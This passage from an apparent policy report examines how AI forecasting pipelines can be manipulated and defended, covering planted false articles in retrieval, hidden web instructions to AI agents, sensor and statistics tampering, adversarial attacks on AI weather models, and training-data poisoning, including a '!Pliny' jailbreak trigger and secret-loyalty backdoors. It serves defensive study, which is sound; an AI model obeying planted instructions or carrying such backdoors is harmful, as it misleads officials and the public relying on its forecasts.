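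Research institutes need at least as much care. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which appears to be central to a Russian influence operation. Its website offers research papers, many apparently copied, and names experts who had never heard of it. The operators also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic websites. If a ministry approves a whole academic repository, the system can read anything people upload there. It is safer to approve only particular journals, institutes or sections of a site, and to exclude press releases and guest contributions.

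On normal days, the main drawback of a list of approved sources is that it leaves out some news. Lu and Zhang found no loss of accuracy, but most of their questions came from Polymarket, where big outlets cover many of the topics. The first report of an outbreak may come from a local radio station that no list based on frequency would include, so staff who know the region should choose its sources. The system can still collect reports from unlisted sources for a person to read, as long as it does not use them in the forecast.

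### Filtering passages and splitting the archive

An approved outlet can still publish a false story, so the next step is to check the text itself. In passage filtering, a model reads each retrieved passage separately and judges whether it is fabricated. The system drops any passage that fails and forecasts from the rest.

Partitioned retrieval limits how much any one article can influence the final forecast. Zhang and Stadie split their archive into eight parts, made a separate forecast from each part and took the median. A single false article is in only one part, so it can affect only one of the eight forecasts.

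Suppose the eight forecasts for measure A are 0.58, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.62, 0.63, 0.64 and 0.65. The median is 0.62. If a false article lowers the 0.64 forecast to 0.10, the median falls only to 0.615, and A stays ahead of B, which has 0.58. A plain average would fall to 0.55, and the ministry would pick B.

A defender can also combine the two by filtering the passages within each part. These are Zhang and Stadie's results on share-price questions:

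| Defence | Opposing forecasts that one false article reverses | Attack that gets past it | Decisions changed with no attack | Genuine passages discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 23% (74% undefended) | A genuine article with one altered fact: 32% | 27% (18% from simply running the system again) | 34% |
| Partitioning | 14% (82% undefended) | Four versions of the same false story: 38% | 21% (9% from running again) | None |
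| Both | 11% | Sixteen copies of an altered genuine article: 18% | 29% (9% from running again) | 39% |

About 9% to 20% of forecasts, depending on the system, reverse by chance even without a false article. Each defence therefore stopped nearly all of the effect of one false article.

Filtering removed 99.7% of the invented articles, but also 47% of the genuine articles with fresh news. A model cannot confirm a sudden outbreak from memory, so the filter may discard the news that a ministry most needs. Filtering also weakened the forecasts. Only 37% of those that had been strong enough to act on stayed that strong and kept the same direction.

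The filter is much weaker against a real article in which someone has changed one fact, because the rest of the article is genuine. It removed only 35% of these altered articles, and they reversed as many forecasts with the filter as without it. The filter still helps because it forces attackers to use altered articles, which reverse 32% of opposing forecasts, instead of wholly invented ones, which would have reversed 74%.

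Other filters use different clues and have different weaknesses. Lu and Zhang tried one that removes text with unusually predictable wording, a common sign of machine writing. At first it caught every planted article and wrongly removed 5% of genuine ones, but it caught only 31% of planted articles after a small change in how the attacker generated the text. *GuardRAG* (2026) flags groups of suspiciously similar documents. It works less well when the search returns only a few planted documents, and it may discard genuine reports that agree. *RAGSentinel* (2026) flags documents that differ from the rest and offers a mathematical guarantee, but only if most of the retrieved documents are honest. An attacker could easily break that condition on a subject that few reporters cover by publishing more than they do.

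Partitioning fails when versions of a false story land in enough parts of the archive to affect most of the forecasts, because the attacker then controls the median. Partitioning also weakens the response to real news, by about a third in Zhang and Stadie's tests, because a scoop is confined to one part, as a false article would be.

The combination held against four copies of either kind. Getting past it took sixteen copies of an altered genuine article, and even then the effect was modest. That test had only 42 questions, so the 18% in the table is uncertain. However, the combination raised the share of forecasts too weak to act on from 62% to 76%, and each forecast needed 48 calls to a model, 40 of them for filtering. Zhang and Stadie found no measurable loss of accuracy, but their test could not have detected a loss of a few percentage points.

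That tradeoff makes sense for a small number of important decisions. If a forecast is too weak to act on when the ministry chooses between A and B, the decision goes back to its epidemiologists and takes somewhat longer. For hundreds of routine forecasts a week, using verified sources and checking stories that have only one source would probably be better.

### Systems that search the open web

A system that searches the open web cannot use this form of partitioning, because the web cannot be divided into eight fixed parts. That leaves only the filter among the defences Zhang and Stadie tested, and an attacker can defeat it by altering a genuine article.

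A weaker version of partitioning can still work after the search has finished. Lu and Zhang had their model make one forecast from each retrieved article, plus one with no article, and took the median. With one planted article, the average shift fell from 0.13 to 0.03, below the health ministry's margin of 0.04. With five planted articles, the shift was still 0.13. The defence slightly improved the forecaster's ordinary Brier score, from 0.250 to 0.222. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a similar method for factual questions cut an attack's success rate from 57.5% to 38.2%. Adding further defences lowered it to 21.3%, but answers took eleven times as long.

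Making one forecast per independent source would be an improvement, because ten websites repeating the same wire story would then count once. An attacker would need several sources that appear unconnected. Zhang and Stadie suggest something similar but have not measured how much genuine news it would lose. Deciding which sources are independent is hard because one person can own many websites.

For its most important decisions, a ministry can avoid the open web. It can build its own archive from verified feeds, search it on its own machines, and apply filtering and partitioning. Searching locally also helps keep the question private. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment called MosaicLeaks, in which an attacker who saw only an agent's web searches could work out the purpose of the research and the answers to some private questions. The ministry can still run a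 second system on the open web. If the two systems' forecasts differ by more than the decision margin, its staff should find out which documents account for the difference.

Operators can test how much a forecast depends on each source by removing the sources one at a time and running the forecast again. If removing one report moves measure A from 0.55 to 0.62, a person should check that report before the minister sees the forecast. Zhang and Stadie paid about $0.26 for each run of their rebuilt AIA Forecaster, so testing twenty sources once would cost about $5. Each test needs several runs, because forecasts vary by chance. Operators should remove reports of the same event together, because any that remain could hide the effect of removing the others.

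Anyone checking a source must read the text that the system read. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a website can recognise an AI agent and show it a false page while showing everyone else a clean one. A person who only clicks the link will then find nothing wrong, which is one reason to save a copy of every retrieved page. The same survey describes web pages with hidden instructions to AI systems, most of them invisible to human readers. A filter for false news may miss these instructions, so the system also needs a filter that detects them.

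### How far the results apply to policy

When Zhang and Stadie gave a model a false article, it reversed 88% of its opposing forecasts on politics, compared with 51% on sports. Lu and Zhang's sample included 20 questions from INFER, the forecasting platform that supported US government agencies. Five articles flipped 70% of those forecasts, about the same share as for Polymarket questions. So few questions provide only weak evidence, but they give no reason to think that policy questions are safer.

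Forecasts that cover a longer period seem harder to reverse with a false article. The false article that reversed 72% of simple systems' share-price forecasts for the next seven days reversed 54% of those for the next thirty. For the rebuilt Grok system, the rate fell from 95% to 39%. Lu and Zhang also found smaller effects on questions from Metaculus, which tend to cover longer periods and define their outcomes in more detail. Many policy questions concern events months or years away, so a single article may change those forecasts less. This does not help officials who must decide this week whether to evacuate a town or close a border.

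Both studies mainly counted forecasts that changed sides, from "no" to "yes" or from "down" to "up", but smaller changes can alter many policy decisions. The health ministry would switch from A to B after a change of 0.04, with both forecasts still above 0.5, and neither study would have counted that as a flip. The studies' flip rates could therefore understate the risk to close decisions.

Neither study compared forecasts for rival policy options. A false report that the outbreak is spreading faster might lower the forecasts for A and B by similar amounts and leave the choice unchanged, whereas a false report that A had failed in another country would lower only the forecast for A. When staff have time to check only a few documents, they should start with those that favour one option over another.

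Policy forecasts also draw on material that neither study tested, such as think-tank reports and country rankings. The International Burke Institute publishes a "sovereignty index" that praises Russia and denigrates Western countries. A fake-news filter might well let such an index through, and a forecasting system could then treat its scores as measurements.

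## Protecting sensor readings and official statistics

Forecasting pipelines usually treat temperatures, river levels and case counts as facts, so they are less likely to reject a false measurement than a planted false article. An attacker may also be able to falsify a measurement without any computer skills.

### Two temperature spikes in Paris

In April 2026, Polymarket users could bet on each day's highest temperature in Paris. The site reportedly settled these bets using a single sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the national weather service, Météo-France (Euronews, 2026). *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that at about 7 p.m. on 6 April, after an afternoon that had averaged 18 °C, the reading jumped to 22 °C and then fell back. On 15 April, the temperature had reached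 18.8 °C and was falling when the reading rose from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

One user staked $119 on the second day and made $21,398. The stake was 20 times the user's usual bet, and the user deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Reports of one user's winnings on 6 April range from $14,000 to almost €30,000.

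People outside Météo-France raised the alarm. Both spikes were flagged by members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, and by Ruben Hallali, who had reason to watch the airport's readings closely because his company certifies insurance that pays out on them alone. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the second spike. Relative humidity at the airport fell sharply at about the same time, as it does when air is heated without added moisture. The station's temperature and humidity readings were therefore consistent with each other, and a check limited to that station would have found little unusual except the speed of the change.

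Météo-France inspected the station and complained to the airport police. It cited the data and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", according to the news site DL News. Forum users suggested that somebody had used a hairdryer or a lighter. On 19 April Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget airport, so the bets still depended on one instrument. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May. On 16 July the French gambling regulator, ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket for promoting illegal gambling. In *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), the regulator listed the weather bets among its concerns but wrote only that the sensors "may have been hacked".

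Infoclimat's members noticed the first spike within about three hours, but the bets still paid out. The Philippine typhoon scheme paid within two minutes of an alert, so it would have sent the money long before anyone noticed a similar spike. Schemes that pay this quickly need to run their checks before paying.

### A false drought in Colorado and Kansas

If someone heated the Paris sensor, they had to reach only one instrument. Two Colorado ranchers and their helpers tampered with rain gauges across two states. American farmers can buy insurance that pays when rainfall in their area drops below a chosen share of the average, such as 80%, even if the grass grows well. According to The Colorado Sun (2024), the government measures rainfall in squares 17 miles across, each with at least four reliable weather stations.

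Between July 2016 and June 2017, the group covered gauges with blades from farm machinery and, in one member's case, a cake pan. They also filled gauges with silicone and cut their wires. By the end of June 2017, they had collected about $3 million. The ranchers later agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle civil claims, and a court ordered them to pay $3.1 million in restitution. One rancher went to prison for two months and the other for six, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado.

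Weather service staff watched storms pass over gauges that recorded nothing, and technicians filed more than a dozen repair tickets. But the head of the regional office told The Colorado Sun that it "did not occur" to her or her staff that people were responsible. Staff connected the failures to fraud only when crop-insurance investigators, who had seen warning signs in their own records, contacted the weather service. A farmhand who had taken part later said that the fraud had been going on since at least 2010. His word is weak evidence because he was trying to profit from a whistleblower claim, but if he was right, the fraud went undetected for six years.

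This kind of fraud can also mislead people the fraudsters did not intend to deceive. At least one of the gauges was at an airport and belonged to the US Federal Aviation Administration, according to the television station 9NEWS. Forecasters use real-time rainfall data from such gauges to warn of flash floods.

### Checking readings one at a time

Physical security comes first because it is the only check that can prevent tampering. The US Geological Survey collects rainfall data at about 3,400 places, mostly beside river gauges that its staff visit about once every six weeks, so a covered rain gauge could go unnoticed for over a month. A ministry cannot guard thousands of sites, but it can list the few stations that could push a forecast over a threshold and pay for fences, cameras and a switch that sends an alert when someone opens the housing. It should also send repair tickets for those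 stations to the people who handle the payments or decisions. In Colorado, that could have helped investigators connect the gauge repairs to the payments sooner.

The next check compares each station's reading with an estimate that software makes from the stations around it. The software divides the gap between the two by the gap's usual size, measured as a standard deviation. If the estimate is 17 °C and the standard deviation is 1 °C, a reading of 22 °C is five standard deviations out. The check works well for temperature, which changes gradually across a region, but less well for rain, since a thunderstorm can hit one gauge and miss the next. It fails if the attacker has also tampered with the neighbouring stations.

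A different type of instrument can help in that case. For example, radar would show rain over a covered gauge. But the US National Weather Service uses USGS gauges to help calibrate its radar estimates, so enough false gauge readings could distort those estimates as well. Anyone who checks one instrument against another should find out whether the second depends on the first.

Weather services also compare readings with the model's short-range forecast. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) explains that a forecasting centre estimates the current state of the atmosphere by balancing new observations against a short forecast made from earlier ones, a step called data assimilation. If the forecast is 17 °C, the sensor reads 19 °C and the two are equally reliable, the estimate is 18 °C. The centre rejects readings that are too far from the forecast,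 so it would probably reject a five-degree spike.

A small, persistent error is harder to catch because it gradually shifts the prediction against which the sensor is checked. Suppose the true temperature stays at 17 °C, the sensor keeps reading 19 °C, and nothing else corrects the model. The model's estimate rises to 18 °C, then 18.5 °C, then 18.75 °C. Each new prediction starts from the last estimate, so the gap between prediction and sensor shrinks from 2 degrees to 1 and then 0.5, and the false reading starts to look normal. In real models, other observations can help correct the estimate. For each of its most important stations, a ministry can also request a prediction that has never used that station's data.

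### Testing many stations together

An attacker who can alter many stations doesn't need a large change at any of them. Suppose the readings at 20 stations each differ from the predicted temperature by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The usual alarm sounds at three standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees. An attacker raises every reading by 0.4 degrees, or 0.8 standard deviations. Each station then has about a 1.4% chance of setting off its alarm, and there is about a 75% chance that none of the 20 alarms will sound.

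The average of the 20 gaps is much less noisy. Its standard error is 0.5/√20, or 0.11 degrees, so a shift of 0.4 is 3.6 standard errors and usually sets off an alarm set at three. Another joint test divides each gap by 0.5, squares the results and adds them up. For honest stations the sum averages 20, with a standard deviation of 6.3. This test finds changes in either direction but is weaker when all the changes point the same way:

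| Tampering | Shift at each altered station | Shift in the average | Rise in the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One station raised by 5 degrees | 10 | 2.2 | 16 |
| All 20 raised by 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Ten raised by 0.4, ten lowered by 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 |

*Each figure is the number of standard deviations or standard errors from the value expected without tampering.*

The tampering in the last row would usually get past all three tests. If the ten raised stations were all in the north, comparing the northern average with the southern one would give 3.6 again, but the defender would have to think of making that comparison. The defender could sensibly start by testing whichever difference would change the decision.

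These figures also depend on the stations' errors being independent. If a fifth of the variance came from an error they all shared, such as a forecast that was too cold for the whole region, the standard error of the average would rise to 0.24 degrees, and the 0.4-degree shift would be only 1.6 standard errors. A defender should estimate the noise in the average from past averages, because calculating it from single stations can make the test look far more sensitive than it is.

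### How little an AI weather model needs

AI weather models may be vulnerable to input changes much smaller than 0.4 degrees. Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast, a leading Google model that starts from more than five million values on a global grid. They used the model's published weights to work out which combination of tiny changes would have the greatest effect two days later. They aimed to create false forecasts of extreme weather at 100 sites chosen at random from the world's 1,000 largest population centres.

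In one study of the AI weather model GenCast, raising the ordinary noise in the data by about 0.08% was enough, on average, to make the model predict extreme heat or wind, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. At the largest change allowed, 0.25%, the forecasts rose by an average of 24.6 °C for temperature, 30.7 metres a second for wind and 221 millimetres for rain over 12 hours. By the study's estimate, someone who controlled one of about 100 weather satellites could alter the data this much.

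The attack could also hide real disasters. In a test on Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the altered forecast showed no heavy rain in the target area. It showed the storm releasing its rain over the ocean and weakening before landfall, so the intermediate steps would have looked plausible to a forecaster. In another test, the altered forecast no longer showed Hurricane Katrina heading for New Orleans.

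Joint tests barely helped detect the attacks. Imgrund and colleagues assumed a defender who knew the usual noise perfectly and tested for any excess, much as the sum of squares does. The test caught about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain. An average over the whole grid would have found nothing, because the attacks were designed so that the changes to each variable cancelled out. The same test caught two older, cruder attacks more than 95% of the time, except for one attack on temperature, which it caught 46% of the time.

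These attacks were simulated, and a real one would be harder. Imgrund and colleagues altered the finished grid, whereas someone who controlled a satellite could alter only the raw observations that go into it. An attacker would also need to predict the coming weather and keep up the deception as new forecasts replaced old ones. Without the model's weights, the attacker would have to work by trial and error, and even 1,000 trials on a system that forecasts every 12 hours would take 500 days. However, many leading weather models are public, and a state that operates satellites might be able to overcome the other obstacles.

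Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, tried to change the predicted tracks of hurricanes, using ten major storms. They attacked GraphCast, another Google model, connected to a program that traces storm tracks in its forecasts. They allowed larger changes than Imgrund and colleagues did, up to three standard deviations at any point. The attack succeeded in 65% of cases, meaning that the forecast matched at least half the positions on the attacker's chosen track to within about 220 kilometres.

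The attack could shift a storm's forecast track only so far. For Hurricane Zeta, it succeeded when the false track was on average 180 or 240 kilometres from the original, and failed at 480 and 755 kilometres. At 755 kilometres, the real storm still disappeared from the forecast without a false one replacing it, which would be enough for an attacker who wanted a city to stay unprepared.

Deng and colleagues also built a detector that learned what normal inputs look like. It flagged 30% of the altered inputs on its most sensitive setting and none on its least sensitive. After they adjusted it using examples of the attack on other storms, the most sensitive setting caught 80%, with no false alarms on the ten clean inputs, but the least sensitive still caught none. Defenders should therefore attack their own models and use the results to tune their detectors, though a new kind of attack may still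 get through.

Historical measurements need protection too, because models learn from them. Deng and colleagues cite an experiment by Chichifoi and others in which several organisations trained a weather model together. Compromising a few participants distorted temperature forecasts across large regions.

### Errors that satisfy the equations

Some false readings cannot be detected, even in principle. Suppose two rivers join, with a gauge on each and a third below the junction. The third reading should equal the sum of the other two, so a defender can check it against them. Suppose also that a flood scheme pays out when the flow below the junction exceeds 3,100 cubic metres a second.

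| | First river | Second river | Below the junction | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flows | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 0 |
| One gauge altered | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,200 | 200 |
| Two gauges altered | 2,000 | 1,200 | 3,200 | 0 |

In the last row the scheme pays out for a flood that isn't coming, and the readings fit together perfectly. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved the general result in 2009 for electricity grids, whose operators use the same kind of check to find faulty meters. Write the readings as

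*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *x* is the list of unknown quantities (here the flows in the two rivers), *H* describes how each reading depends on them, and *e* is noise. The operator finds the best estimate *x̂* and looks at the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the part of the readings that the estimate cannot explain. A large residual suggests a fault.

Now suppose an attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any false change in the flows. The best estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

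(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The residual is exactly the same as before the change, so no test based on residuals can detect the tampering, however many readings it combines. The attacker must know the equations and control enough instruments. With *m* instruments and *n* unknown quantities, controlling any *m* − *n* + 1 instruments is always enough. In the river example, that means any two of the three gauges. Adding gauges raises this number, although some layouts have weak points where controlling fewer is enough.

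The proof assumes simpler equations than those that govern the atmosphere, so it doesn't carry over exactly to weather forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues suggest checking observations for violations of physical laws, since their attack was not designed to obey those laws. But an attacker could design one that does, and untampered observations also violate the laws slightly because instruments are imperfect.

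### What trusted sensors restore

Defending against this tampering requires some instruments that the attacker cannot alter. If these trusted instruments are enough to work out every unknown quantity, any false change in those quantities will conflict with at least one trusted reading. For the rivers, any two trusted gauges are enough. A single trusted gauge below the junction still protects the flood payment, because the attacker can no longer fake the total. However, the attacker could make the first river look fuller and the second emptier, which would matter if officials were choosing which valley to evacuate. A ministry with money for only one secure gauge should therefore place it to measure the quantity that decides the payment or the evacuation.

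Even trusted instruments have noise, so an attacker can still hide a change of about that size. The ministry should compare the noise with its decision margin, which is the gap between the forecast and the threshold. A gauge accurate to 50 cubic metres a second gives good protection when the forecast is 500 below the threshold but very little when it is 20 below.

An instrument is more trustworthy if it is run by separate staff, uses a separate data connection and is calibrated regularly. A second sensor on the same mast, maintained by the same contractor, adds little protection. The ministry can run its forecast once with all the data and once with only the trusted data. The second forecast will usually be less accurate, but if the two lead to different decisions, the ministry should find out why before acting. For military and space operations, Imgrund and colleagues recommend using only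 trusted sources, even though this reduces accuracy.

They are more doubtful about checking AI forecasts against traditional physics-based models. If forecasters do this only when the AI predicts something extreme, they will miss an attack that hides a storm. A disagreement also doesn't prove tampering, since the AI model is often the better one. Running both models every time would address the first objection, but it would not help against a false reading large enough to mislead both.

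### Official statistics and case counts

Many people handle a disease case count between the clinic and the ministry, so it could be altered without tampering with a sensor. Attackers might also have more to gain from altering it as officials rely more on AI to analyse data. In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco (2026) argues that this reliance creates an opportunity to use data corruption as a military strategy, with consequences for civilian users too.

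The checks used for sensors also apply to official statistics. Instead of fencing off a sensor, the health ministry can limit who may enter or revise figures and require a second person to approve changes. It can compare each district with its neighbours, and this week's count with the number its own model predicted. It should also test the districts jointly, because a small amount of under-reporting looks like chance in any one district. Suppose 20 districts have an expected count of 100 cases each, with a standard deviation of about 10 from random variation. Removing 8% of cases everywhere leaves about 92 in each district, which is within normal variation. But the national total falls from 2,000 to 1,840, which is again 3.6 standard deviations too low, because the total's standard deviation is only about 45.

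Real case counts vary more than this, and their errors are often correlated across districts. A public holiday or a shortage of tests, for example, can lower every district's figures in the same week. A low total is therefore a reason to check with the clinics, but a poor basis for accusing anyone of tampering.

Tampering aimed at a particular choice would be harder to detect. Suppose five districts are trying out measure B, and someone removes 8% of the cases in those districts to make B look effective. After one week, the districts' combined total is only 1.8 standard deviations below what is expected. After four weeks of tampering, the shortfall reaches 3.6 standard deviations, assuming the weeks are independent. In an outbreak, the ministry may have to choose between A and B before then, so it should check the trial districts by hand from the start.

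During a viral epidemic, someone who can edit every table in the central health statistics office could lower the reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths in proportion, so that the tables still agree with each other. Only figures that bypass that office would reveal the change. A few clinics could report directly to a separate body, or another agency could measure the virus in sewage. These sources are often too noisy to replace the official count, but they can show that it no longer tracks the epidemic.

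Independent copies help with a different problem, later changes to the record. Schwägerl (2026) reports in *Why Germany is building an ark for US climate data* that scientists are preparing to transfer vast amounts of US climate data to Hamburg because they fear the Trump administration might meddle with it. A copy would expose any later alteration, but not a figure that was false when the agency first published it. Agencies also revise statistics for good reasons, so a forecasting pipeline should keep the old and new figures and run the forecast on each. If the revision alone would change the decision, officials should ask the agency to explain it.

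Country rankings and other composite scores need stricter treatment because they may not be based on measurements. If a publisher such as the International Burke Institute does not release the data and formula for its index, nobody else can recalculate the scores, and the pipeline should treat them as opinion.

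## Protecting the model's training data and weights

Someone who tampers with a model's training data or weights can bias its forecasts even if it reads only genuine documents and accurate measurements. Checks on sources and sensors would not detect this. The health ministry's model, for example, might read accurate reports about the outbreak and give measure A a 0.55 chance of containing it, when an untampered model would have given 0.62.

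Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining uses trillions of words, mostly from the public web. Post-training uses smaller, mostly private datasets to teach the model to follow instructions. A ministry or its contractor may then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on data such as past forecasts and their outcomes. Anyone can publish text that a developer might use for pretraining, but tampering with the later stages usually takes an insider.

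### Slants, backdoors and swapped weights

The crudest method is to publish large amounts of slanted text and hope that developers train on it. Russia's Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, has published millions of articles designed for the programs that collect text for AI. Dave Banerjee, who co-wrote the IAPS report, found no good evidence that these articles have changed any model through training. Chatbots sometimes cite the sites when a web search turns up little else, which is a problem with retrieval rather than training.

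Public text has produced at least one working backdoor. Grok 4's training data included many posts from X by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who publishes prompts that defeat safety rules. Typing "!Pliny" then switched off the model's safeguards. Banerjee believes this was an accident. IAPS describes a deliberate case from 2025, when Pliny put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model.

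A trigger can also be an ordinary fact about the question. The experimental AI agent in *SilentCall* (2026) leaks login details only when the system date is in 2026. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used triggers such as the user's location, network address or language. A forecasting question already names a country, a topic and a deadline, so an attacker could use one of those as the trigger without adding anything to the prompt. Hershkovitz warns that attackers could plant such behaviour in advance and leave it dormant until a crisis.

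Someone with access to the machines that run the model can replace it with a biased copy trained elsewhere, which IAPS calls a model swap attack. No check on the training data would reveal the swap.

### Why a narrow bias is harder to find

Suppose the ministry tests its model on 1,000 resolved questions, each about an event that had a 30% chance of happening. If tampering has raised every forecast by 10 percentage points, the average forecast will be 40%, but only about 30% of the events will have happened. Chance usually moves that share by only about 1.4 percentage points, about a seventh of the gap.

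Now suppose the tampering affects only forecasts about one disease, and five of the 1,000 questions concern it. The noise over five questions is about 0.20, twice the bias. The average Brier score for the whole test gets worse by only 0.00005. Adding questions would help only if they were about that disease, and few such questions may have been resolved.

This is why IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) worries least about a general slant. It regards secret loyalties as the gravest long-term threat. A model with a secret loyalty would find its own ways to serve an attacker's interests in many situations, without a trigger. IAPS judged that models could not yet do this.

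Banerjee points out that a backdoor will probably show up in testing if it activates often, but has limited reach if it activates rarely. Limited reach matters less to someone attacking a forecasting system, who may care about only one decision.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

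Attackers therefore seem to need roughly the same number of poisoned documents however much clean data the model is trained on, which makes filtering difficult. IAPS gives the example of a model trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If a filter removed 99.9% of the poison, an attacker would need to plant 250,000 documents instead of 250, but these would still be only about 0.0003% of the data. The example assumes that 250 documents would also work on a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained.

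Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch languages. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and subtler behaviour can take far more data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models to encourage extreme acts that would help a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase worked every time after about 900 training examples. The secret loyalty took about 60,000 and still appeared in only about 70% of the conversations designed to bring it out. It almost never appeared in conversations about other politicians.

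Training data that is harmless alone can also become harmful when mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on those lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

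Their explanation is that Michael's name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the model mostly links German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the hidden influence, which shifts the link to the name. They describe this with a simple formula:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

*L* is how much of the trait appears when the trigger is present, *P* is the number of poisoned examples, and *N* is the number of clean ones. *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. *a* is the model's resistance to linking the trait to the task, and *c* is its resistance to linking the trait to the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76.

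The experiments used small models, and nearly all the language-model tests involved fine-tuning with small add-on files, so the effect may not carry over to pretraining. It still matters to a ministry that buys fine-tuning data. The ministry may find nothing when it tests the purchased data alone, then activate the backdoor by mixing in its own clean data, so it should test the model trained on the final mixture. It could also remove names, tags and templates that distinguish one supplier's examples from the rest. Removing the name stopped the effect in all nine versions of the German experiment that Clarke and colleagues tried, but they have not tested this as a general defence.

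None of these experiments involved forecasting. The researchers taught models to produce gibberish, speak German or encourage extremism, all of which are easy to recognise. Someone attacking the health ministry would want to shift a probability by a few percentage points and have the model give plausible reasons for the new figure. Genuine documents might override such a bias, or the bias might persist because it affects every run in the same direction. Until someone tests this, defenders should treat poisoned forecasts as plausible but undemonstrated.

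### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest developer can plant backdoors that no practical test will detect. Their theorem concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loans to approve or refuse. The developer delivers a classifier *h* and keeps a secret key. With the key, the developer can take any input *x* and make a slightly different input *x′* that gets the opposite answer:

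*h*(*x′*) ≠ *h*(*x*)

One version of the theorem applies to any classifier, but assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. The backdoor changes the answer only when the input contains a valid digital signature made with the secret key, perhaps hidden in the last digits of some numbers. If the signature scheme is secure, a tester without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, because that would require forging a signature.

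The other version holds even if the tester can inspect the weights and training data, but it covers only certain training methods. One is random Fourier features, which is much simpler than the methods behind language models, and another produces a network with a single hidden layer. The developer uses the agreed data and method and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. To tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to models trained by any method, including language models, if the developer scrambles the finished model to hide how it works. That proof needs the stronger assumption that indistinguishability obfuscation, a very powerful form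 of scrambling, is possible.

A ministry therefore cannot prove by testing alone that an untrusted supplier's model has no backdoor. But these backdoors need an input that only the key holder can make. To use one against a forecasting system, an attacker might have to place that input in a document that the system retrieves, and limiting retrieval to verified sources would make this harder. The theorem does not apply to a backdoor that affects every question about one disease, because a tester could trigger it by asking about the disease.

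Attackers who can only poison training data are also more limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers can teach a model to recognise a backdoor's trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can train another model to recognise it too. The defender must first collect the examples, which may be the hardest part, and the proof does not cover how to notice that a backdoor exists. It does suggest that the best-hidden backdoors require control over more than the labels in the training data.

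### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. The paper illustrates the idea with a program that gets about 15% of sums wrong. Suppose 20 + 30 is one of those sums. You can pick a random number, such as 17, ask the program for 20 + 17 and 30 − 17, and then ask it to add the two answers, 37 and 13. If you repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common result, you will almost certainly get 50.

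The same approach works on a model if the answers to many random cases determine the answer to the one you care about. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that it works when the true answers roughly follow a linear or polynomial rule, or come from a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The cleaned model then gives essentially the same answers whether or not the original had a backdoor.

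Nobody has shown that the chance of measure A containing an outbreak follows any such rule. A statistical model with a few numerical inputs might follow one closely enough, but a language model that reads the news probably would not. Ministries therefore have to rely mainly on controlling how developers build and run language models.

### Protecting each step from data to forecast

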